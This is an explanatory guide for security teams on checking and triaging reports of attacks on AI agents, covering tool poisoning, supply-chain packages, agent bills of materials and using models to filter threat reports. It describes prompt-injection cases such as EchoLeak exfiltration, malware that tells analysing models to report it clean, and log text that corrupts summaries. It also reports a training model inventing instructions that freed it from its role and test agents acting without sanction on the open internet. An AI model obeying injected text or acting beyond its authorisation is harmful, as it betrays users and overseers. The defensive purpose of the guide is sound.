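OWASP's lists come late in the sequence, and many people check them. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-leader of the agentic list, names a review board of eleven experts. Six of them worked for Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Oracle, Cisco or the security firm Zenity, and others came from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP also consulted banks, manufacturers and government agencies. Companies that build agents know a lot about how they fail, but some of them also sell the recommended protection.

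The process is more reliable for agreed categories than for the details of individual cases. In the slides, the example for "agent goal hijack" is a variant of EchoLeak in which Copilot sends earlier emails and attachments to an outsider. In the real attack, Copilot sent no email, and the data left when the browser loaded an image. A company that prepared only for the slide's version might watch outgoing mail and miss the image request. The category names also change between drafts. One slide has "Agent Behavior Hijack" where others have "Agent Goal Hijack", so a search for one name may miss documents that use the other.

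### Developers and governments

AI developers and government bodies publish on their own schedules. A system card appears on the day of a model's release, when buyers most need the information, but the developer chooses the tests and writes up the results. The figures Schneier quotes for Opus 5 may be correct, but Anthropic chose which comparison to publish.

Sometimes only a model's developer can discover a problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports on unexpected behaviour in its models. In one, a model in training had to summarise its own work before continuing, and in the summary it invented instructions that freed it from its usual role. OpenAI saw no change in what the model did afterwards and described the behaviour as extremely rare. Nobody outside the company can check how rare it was.

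The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for the government and has no product to sell, but it can still have an interest in how an incident is presented, as when it had to report its own mistake. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. By 5 August, Willison was discussing the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts. According to the paper, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and knows of no resulting harm.

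Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, took part in the public contest on indirect injection described by Dziemian and colleagues. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes advice, such as David C's post of December 2025. The American cyber agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A CISA listing is strong evidence of real attacks, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that there have been none.

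### Tool poisoning, April 2025 to October 2026

The history of tool poisoning shows how long each stage can take.

| Date | Publication | Time since the first post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | Invariant Labs names and demonstrates the attack | |
| 9 April 2025 | Willison discusses it on his blog | 8 days |
| 11 April 2025 | Invariant Labs launches a scanner for it | 10 days |
| 2 May 2025 | Rehberger posts on untrusted MCP servers | 31 days |
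| December 2025 | OWASP's agentic list covers poisoned tools under supply chain | 8 months |
| January 2026 | An academic AI conference, AAAI, includes a benchmark for the attack | 9 months |
| August 2026 | USENIX Security includes the skill registry study by Liu and colleagues | 16 months |
| October 2026 | Ox Security completes its study of registries | 18 months |

Invariant Labs urged users to be careful with other people's servers. Ten days later, its *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) cited the research behind that warning as a reason to use the company's new scanner. This commercial interest doesn't make the finding wrong, and Willison took it seriously within eight days, describing it as a specialised form of prompt injection in a post that Keshwani (2025) reproduces.

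HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* mentions the benchmark, MCPTox. OWASP added poisoned tools to its list before AAAI met, so the listing rested largely on demonstrations and expert judgement. Counts from public registries took longest to appear. For most of the first year, a company could learn within days that the attack worked and how to guard against it, but not how many malicious tools or skills were in circulation. A company that waited for a count would have left its agents unprotected for a year or more.

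### Old attacks, new names

Willison calls coining and promoting new terms a "weird hobby" of his. A good name helps people find and discuss a problem, but it can also make an old attack look new. Lyons's report calls Guan's method a new type of prompt injection, while The Next Web describes its core as indirect prompt injection. Khan had already published an attack on Cline in February 2026 that used the title of a GitHub issue in much the same way, but Guan had reported his finding to Anthropic the previous October. Publication dates alone don't show who found an attack first, because researchers may have reported it privately months earlier. A similar dispute arose over "protocol pivoting" later in 2026.

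The same name can also refer to different things. Rehberger's "AI Kill Chain" has three steps: an injection, a model that misuses its privileges, and a tool that runs without approval. The "promptware kill chain" of Brodt and colleagues has seven stages. Someone who reads that an attack "completed the kill chain" needs to know which one.

Credit also gets lost as a story spreads. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted Guan, but The Next Web names only Guan. The omitted names can help a reader find the original work or a later paper by the same people.

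### Percentages without a base

Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web without giving the count before or after, so the percentage is of little use. SecurityWeek described the same scan accurately but couldn't supply the counts Google left out.

Even a stated total can mislead if the definition is broad. The Next Web cites an audit of nearly 4,000 skills on ClawHub in which more than a third had a security flaw and 13.4% had a critical one. Liu and colleagues confirmed about one skill in 630 as malicious. Both results can be right, because a flawed skill may come from an honest author. A headline that called a third of all skills "dangerous" would hide the difference between flawed and malicious skills.

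"Up to" is another phrase to watch for. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites a January 2026 paper with attack success rates of "up to 84.2%" across 12 agents. That is the highest of several results, not the average, and the agent a given company uses may have resisted the attacks much better.

Vendors sometimes do better than this. To support its change to auto mode, Anthropic reported on 1,053 paid testers who each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. Only 13.6%, or about 143 people, refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such actions. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it stated how many people took part and what counted as a failure, so readers can judge whether paid testers behave like employees with their own files at risk.

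### Merged stories and machine-written summaries

Press accounts can merge separate incidents, as in the claim that the LiteLLM package installed a bot called hackerbot-claw. Readers can also make the opposite error and count one incident several times. ThreatCluster lists Guan's post, the news report by Lyons and the later column as separate entries, although all three concern the same flaws. A company that counted entries to measure the number of attacks would count this case three times.

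Summaries written by language models are quick to produce and usually read well even when they are wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes rapid research notes on new threats, which it labels as made with AI assistance and not officially reviewed. Readers can see from the label that a note needs checking, but people who cite the note as the Alliance's position tend to leave the label out. Ten summaries based on the same article are no better evidence than the article itself, and a mistake in the article may appear in all ten.

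### Tracing a claim to its source

The following steps take a few minutes for most claims:

1. Write down the exact claim, with its number, date and product.
2. Follow the links back to someone who did the work: the person who ran the experiment, the company that operated the system, or the investigator who examined it.
3. If there is no link, search for the researcher's name, the CVE number or an unusual figure, and look at the oldest results first.
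4. Find the claim in the original document and check what it counts, out of how many, and on which version or model.
5. Look for later corrections, and for another party with evidence of its own, such as a registry with download logs.

Envisioning's glossary entry *Lethal Trifecta* shows why it is worth checking the original source. It dates Willison's term to 2024 and lists the three parts as untrusted input, sensitive tools and memory that lasts between sessions. A search for the term leads to the post in which Willison introduced it on 16 June 2025, which lists private data, untrusted content and external communication. The glossary has the wrong year and only one of the three parts right. Its definition would not cover an assistant that has no memory between sessions, even if that assistant could read the user's mail and send data to an attacker.

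Some published claims are hard to trace to a source. The Next Web mentions a "documented case" in which attackers altered the memory of an AI purchasing agent, which then approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. The article names no company, date or investigator. If a search doesn't turn up any of these, the story may still illustrate what could go wrong, but it shouldn't go into a count of real losses.

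## Sorting new findings and acting on them

Checking one claim takes a few minutes, but a security team can come across hundreds of new articles, advisories and papers in a week. Only a few concern systems the company runs. To find them, the team needs a list of those systems and a routine. The team collects new reports, removes duplicates, filters the rest, and compares what remains with the list. It runs tests when it is unclear whether a report applies, then acts and records the decision.

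### An extended bill of materials

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the packages in a system and their versions. With one, a company can check within minutes whether it uses LiteLLM 1.82.8. But an SBOM doesn't show which tools an agent can call or whether the agent can send an email without approval.

In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a list that adds this information and refers to the ordinary SBOM for the packages. They described 13 open-source agents in their format and checked which risks a reviewer could notice from each kind of list. An ordinary SBOM had the necessary fields for 10.5% of the applicable risk categories, a bill of materials for AI models had them for 20.9%, and their list had them for all. The perfect score means little, because they chose both the categories and the fields. The low score for ordinary SBOMs is plausible, since a package list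 has no place for permissions.

A company could start with these entries:

| Component | What to record | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | Exact version and hash, including indirect dependencies | Did we install the malicious version? |
| Models | Provider, exact version, where it runs, and a file hash for downloaded weights | Does a test result apply to our model? |
| Prompts and standing instructions | Hash, owner, date of the last change | Did someone change what the agent is told to do? |
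| MCP servers | Publisher, operator, version, tool names, descriptions and parameters | Has a tool changed since we approved it? |
| Skills | Source, version, hash of the whole folder, requested permissions | Do we use the skill in this report? |
| Memory and document stores | Who can add text, how long it stays | Could an outsider's text come back later? |
| Permissions | Accounts, readable data, possible actions, which actions need approval | What could a hijacked agent do? |
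| Logs | Which inputs and tool calls the company keeps, and for how long | Could we reconstruct an attack? |

For an MCP server, recording the package version isn't enough. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that the tool names, descriptions and parameters directly affect what the agent plans and calls. Chu's sample entry for a file server records that the server may read one folder and write to another.

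No settled standard exists for such a list. Chu presents an "Agent Bill of Materials" as a concept, without software to produce one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) records skills in CycloneDX, a common SBOM format, so that a company's existing vulnerability tools can read the entries. CycloneDX has announced version 2.0, with features for coding agents. Until a standard exists, a company can keep its SBOM and put the other entries in a simple table.

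The list would be useful to an attacker, so it should describe what each credential permits without containing the credential. Dutta and Moharir also allow "unknown" as an entry. These entries show in advance which questions the company can't answer.

Finding everything is harder than choosing the fields. *@skills* (2026) counts 54 different project folders where 75 agents keep their skills, so searching one well-known folder will miss many. Employees also use unapproved tools. Help Net Security, citing IBM data, reports that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting such use.

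The list also has to stay current. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their entries, such as removing an approval step or switching off logging, and their comparison program found them all. The test was easy because each change was already in the list. A program can't detect a new permission that nobody recorded, so the company should generate the list from the agents' actual settings wherever possible.

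### Feeds for machines and feeds for people

A program can process any source that names a product and version in a fixed format, but people have to read the sources that explain a method or an argument.

| Feed | First reader | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| OSV and GitHub advisories | Machine | Listed packages in an affected version |
| CISA's list of exploited flaws | Machine | CVE numbers that apply to listed products |
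| Registry release feeds | Machine | Unexpected new versions of listed packages |
| Tool descriptions from connected MCP servers | Machine | Any difference from the approved text |
| Vendors' bulletins and documentation | Person | Changes to hosted products, which may never get a CVE number |
| Researchers' blogs | Person | Attacks on products or designs in use |
| New preprints | Person, after a keyword search | Methods that get past a defence the company relies on |
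| OWASP's quarterly round-ups | Person | Cases the other feeds missed |

PyPI (2026) publishes a machine-readable feed for each project, with the version number and time of every release. Most new releases are harmless, so comparing the feed with the project's releases on GitHub is more useful than sending an alert for each one. This comparison could have flagged the malicious LiteLLM versions, which never appeared on GitHub. It works only for projects that mark their releases there.

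Searches for specific names produce less noise than searches for "AI security". A team could save queries like these and replace the names with entries from its own list:

| Where | Query | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's advisory database | `type:malware ecosystem:pip affects:litellm` | Malicious versions of a package |
| GitHub's advisory database | `cwe:1427` | Flaws labelled as prompt injection |
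| arXiv | `cat:cs.CR AND abs:"prompt injection" AND abs:email` | Research on one kind of agent |
| Web search | `"azure devops" mcp (vulnerability OR malicious OR "prompt injection")` | Posts about a tool server in use |

The second query misses most relevant flaws, because few advisories carry that label, so it only supplements the searches by product name.

### Removing duplicates

A program can merge items that share a CVE number, an advisory number, or a package name and version. Reports on prompt injection often have none of these, so repeats like the three entries for Aonan Guan's findings are harder to catch.

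*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a common record that describes an attack by its parts, so analysts can compare attacks with different wording. For EchoLeak, the record might contain the carrier (an email), the delivery (Copilot's search), the goal (stealing data) and how the data leaves (an image request). If two articles produce the same record and name the same product, they probably describe the same attack.

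The team should keep the links to all merged articles. A later one may contain a correction or name another affected version.

### What a filter loses

Filtering out most incoming material is normal, although every filter also discards something useful. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) cites research in which companies had cut their intake of raw vulnerability information by 95%.

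Take an invented week with 400 items, of which 10 matter. A filter catches 90% of the items that matter and wrongly passes 5% of the rest:

useful items passed = 0.90 × 10 = 9

irrelevant items passed = 0.05 × 390 = 19.5

The team reads about 28 items, of which 9 are useful, and misses one other useful item. The filter rejects 95% of the irrelevant items, but about two thirds of what it passes is still irrelevant, because it started with 39 times as many irrelevant items as useful ones.

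The table compares this filter with a looser and a tighter one.

| Filter | Share of useful items caught | Share of irrelevant items passed | Items to read each week | Useful items missed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 20% | 88 | 5 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 28 | 52 |
| Tight | 70% | 1% | 11 | 156 |

If each item takes five minutes, moving from the middle filter to the tight one saves about an hour and a half a week but loses two more useful items. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those items are. Missing an advisory for an installed package could cause serious harm, so anything that names a component on the company's list should bypass the filter.

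A team can't easily find out what its filter is missing. The middle filter rejects about 372 items, including one that matters, so someone who reads 20 rejected items at random has about a 5% chance of finding it. It is more efficient to wait until the team learns of an important finding by another route, then check whether the filter had rejected it.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models do this sorting, using 488 articles that Microsoft's threat analysts had accepted or rejected in their daily work. The published rates fit a total of 99 accepted articles, and the counts here are calculated from that total. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o passed about 273 articles, including 98 of the 99 that analysts had accepted. The model o3-mini passed about 226, including 90 of the 99. With o3-mini, the analysts would therefore have had about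 47 fewer articles to read than with GPT-4o, but would have missed 8 more relevant ones.

Giving GPT-4o the full articles made it less selective. It kept all 99 relevant articles but passed about 326 of the 488. The models' priority scores for accepted articles matched the analysts' scores only 55% to 60% of the time.

With short descriptions, GPT-4o wrongly passed about 45% of the irrelevant articles. At that rate, the team in the invented week would have to read about 185 items instead of 28. These models are old, and newer ones may be more selective. A team can measure this by running a model on a few hundred items it has already sorted by hand.

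### How accurately models extract the details

Teams also use models to pull out details, such as which vulnerabilities an attacker used. In earlier studies, 83% to 89% of the details models extracted were correct, but the passages were only about 18 to 106 words long. Mezzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real threat reports that averaged 3,009 words. Without examples in the prompt, the models found 87% to 90% of the CVE numbers they should have found, and 67% to 72% of the numbers they listed were correct. Adding examples raised the share that were correct to between 74% and 79%. After extra training on such reports, the models found only 63% to 69% of the CVE numbers they should have found.

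Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, repeated the exercise with newer models on 315 reports from the same collection. The models found 81% to 99% of the attacker groups, CVE numbers and techniques in the answer key, but only 3% to 34% of what they listed counted as correct. One model listed an average of 15 CVE numbers per report, while the answer key had at most two. The scoring was stricter than in the earlier study, so the lower precision doesn't mean newer models are worse.

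Qian then examined the wrong answers. The models had invented only about 1% of them. About 66% were background mentions, such as a vulnerability the same group had used years earlier, and another 20% were relevant but missing from the answer key. Other language models did this sorting, so the shares are approximate.

A team can avoid much of this problem by not relying on a model to judge which vulnerability an article is mainly about. CVE numbers have a fixed format, so an ordinary program can find every one in the text, and the company's own list determines which ones matter.

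A model's confidence is also useful for deciding what to read first. One measure Qian tested was how often the model gave the same answer when it repeated the task five times. In a simulation, reviewing the 20% of CVE candidates that scored highest on this measure would have covered 96% of the correct ones.

It doesn't show whether an answer is true. When Qian added a sentence falsely naming a vulnerability to each of 45 reports, the two models tested accepted it in 95.6% and 100% of cases. A person with only that text would probably have believed it too. The models failed more clearly when the added sentence said the vulnerability had nothing to do with the case. One model still linked it to the attack in 26.7% of reports, and the other did in 4.5%.

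### When the model reads hostile text

A model that summarises an article about prompt injection also reads any injected text the article quotes, which can disrupt the summary even if the article is honest. Attackers can also disrupt summaries on purpose, for example by adding text to a page about their malicious package so that the summary leaves out the package's name.

Attackers have already tried to influence AI models that analyze malware. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* describes a malware sample from June 2025 that contained instructions for a model to report that it had found no malware. Check Point, which discovered the sample, found that the instructions failed against the models it tested.

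Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, studied the same danger in security logs. Anyone who visits a website chooses some of the text it logs, such as the address they request. The researchers generated logs of attacks, added text meant to mislead, and asked GPT-4o mini to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. The model had no tools, so it could do harm only by giving a wrong answer.

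Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. Text that imitated the structure of the log misled the unprotected model in 96% of cases. Most of these summaries left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it harmless, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. Restricting the output to set templates cut the rate to 38%, and removing suspicious phrases from the input cut it to 27%. Across all tasks and kinds of attack, the average rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with the templates.

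The study used synthetic logs and one small, old model, so current models may well resist better. It does show that taking away a model's tools doesn't protect the accuracy of what it writes. A safe arrangement has to limit what a hijacked model can do and also assume that some summaries will be wrong:

1. An ordinary program downloads the page and removes text that a browser would not display.
2. The model receives one document per session, so that a hostile article can't affect the summary of another. It has no tools, network access, memory or passwords. It also doesn't get the company's list of systems, because a program can do the matching.
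3. The model fills in fixed fields, such as the product, the versions and the claimed effect, and copies the sentence that supports each one.
4. A program checks that these sentences and all numbers occur in the source. It shows the result as plain text, without loading images or links.
5. The summary can change the order in which people read the items, but it can't remove one. Anything that matches the company's list goes to a person whatever the summary contains.
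6. A person opens the original before the company acts on it.

The check in step 4 catches invented details but not misread ones. In an example from Chen, Feng and colleagues, a model reported the identifier of a code change as the fingerprint of a malicious file. The string was genuine, but adding it to a block list would not have protected a company.

A model may also refuse to process a report. In one of Qian's tests, a provider's content policy blocked the material on 15 attack campaigns. The program should pass such documents to a person, because otherwise the team could lose the most explicit reports without noticing.

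### Hours for packages, weeks for research

A malicious package can be published and removed before most people read about it. If a version is available for three hours and someone checks the news once a day at a random time, the chance that they check while it is available is 3/24, or 12.5%.

The real chance of a useful warning is lower, because at first there is nothing to read. In the LiteLLM attack, according to PyPI, 73 minutes passed between the first user report and the quarantine. Someone who checks once a day at a random time would have about a 5% chance of checking within those 73 minutes.

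Automatic controls therefore have to act first. Waiting periods, pinned hashes and lists of approved packages work at night and don't depend on anyone having heard of the attack. The team reads the news to find out afterwards whether the company was exposed. It searches its lock files, pipeline logs, package caches and container images for the malicious version, and treats any password the malware could have read as stolen. It should read the advisory before revoking any credentials, because the Mini Shai-Hulud malware deleted files when a stolen token stopped working.

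Agent projects' frequent releases are another reason to automate. Help Net Security reports that seven of the 53 projects in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* release new versions daily or faster. The fastest, trycua/cua, averaged one release every eight hours. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, the data come from an April 2026 snapshot of GitHub. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* puts Claude Code at about one release a day. OWASP chose which projects to track, so the seven-in-53 figure can't be generalized to all agent software.

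One release every eight hours makes 21 a week, so reviewing each for half an hour would take a company more than ten hours a week for this one project. It is more practical to approve one version every week or two, set the installer to reject all others, and make an exception when an advisory makes a fix necessary. With a three-day waiting period, the company would always be about nine releases behind, which does little harm if none of the nine fixes a serious flaw.

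Research on prompt injection rarely needs such a fast response. A paper usually shows that a type of design is weak, and there is no bad version to remove. For example, the finding that agent programs let new tool code inherit an old permission might lead a company to change how it approves updates, which takes weeks of planning and testing. Reading new papers once a week is enough. However, a paper that describes a working attack on a product the company uses belongs with the urgent advisories.

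### Three reports in triage

For each remaining report, the team asks whether the company is exposed, what access an attacker needs, what harm the attack would cause, how good the evidence is, and what fix is available. It asks about exposure first because it can skip the other questions if the company is clearly not exposed.

Suppose three hypothetical reports arrive on the same morning. An advisory warns that a package for reading PDFs can run code hidden in a file. A preprint reports that emails hijacked an assistant running on a two-year-old model in 92% of scenarios within 100 attempts. A blog post with screenshots claims that a calendar server has started telling agents to send lists of meeting participants to an outside address.

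| | Advisory on the PDF package | Preprint on email hijacking | Post on the calendar server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The support agent uses the affected version | The company's assistant has a similar design but a newer model | The sales team's agent uses the server |
| Attacker access | Anyone can send support an attachment | Anyone can send emails, though the attack may need many | Whoever controls the server already has it |
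| Consequence | Code runs with access to customer records | The assistant could leak an employee's mail | Names and meetings reach an outsider |
| Evidence | The maintainers confirm the flaw | One experiment on an old model | One author, but the company can check its own records |
| Available fix | A new version | No update, but the company can hold outgoing mail for approval | None yet, but the company can disconnect the server |
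| Decision | Update today, then check the logs | Test within two weeks | Disconnect now, then investigate |

The advisory is urgent because outsiders can reach the flaw. If the package were installed but the agent never opened PDFs, the team could wait for the next regular update. It could record that decision in a *VEX* statement, a machine-readable note on whether a known flaw affects a product. CycloneDX has supported these since January 2022, and scanners that read them can stop raising the same alert. In this case, the team has to install the new version without the waiting period, so someone should first confirm that the advisory and the release come from the project.

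The preprint gets the slowest response, despite having the most alarming number, because its 92% success rate applies to another model and to an attacker with 100 attempts. The team can test a copy of its own assistant with the same settings and permissions, using a mailbox of invented messages and a harmless action as the attacker's goal. If no attack succeeds in 30 different scenarios, the true rate could still be close to 10%, so the company may still decide to hold outgoing mail if a single leak would be serious.

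The blog post has the weakest evidence but leads to the quickest action, because disconnecting a calendar server for a day causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, while waiting for confirmation could expose the company's customer contacts. The team can then compare the server's current tool descriptions with the ones it approved, and search the log of tool calls for the outside address.

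Before reconnecting the server, the team can answer three questions that Ox Security recommends, according to Infosecurity Magazine: who controls the tool, whether the company can verify the code the tool runs, and whether the company will know when that code changes. If the server runs on the publisher's own machines, the company cannot verify the code. It then has to decide whether to trust the publisher or find a calendar tool it can run itself.

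### Recording decisions

For every report that reaches triage, the team should record the original source, the matching entry in its list, the decision, the reason for it, and who made it. The team should also record the times, because legal deadlines may apply if a search for exposure shows that an attack succeeded. According to Help Net Security, the deadline is four hours for reporting major incidents under DORA, the EU's rules for the financial sector, and 24 hours for an early warning under NIS2, its general cybersecurity directive.

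The reasons are useful later because the systems change. A team may dismiss a paper on email theft because none of its agents can send email. If another department gives an agent that ability six months later, the paper becomes relevant, but it won't appear in any feed again. So whenever a permission, model or tool server is added to the list, the team should search for old decisions that depended on not having it.
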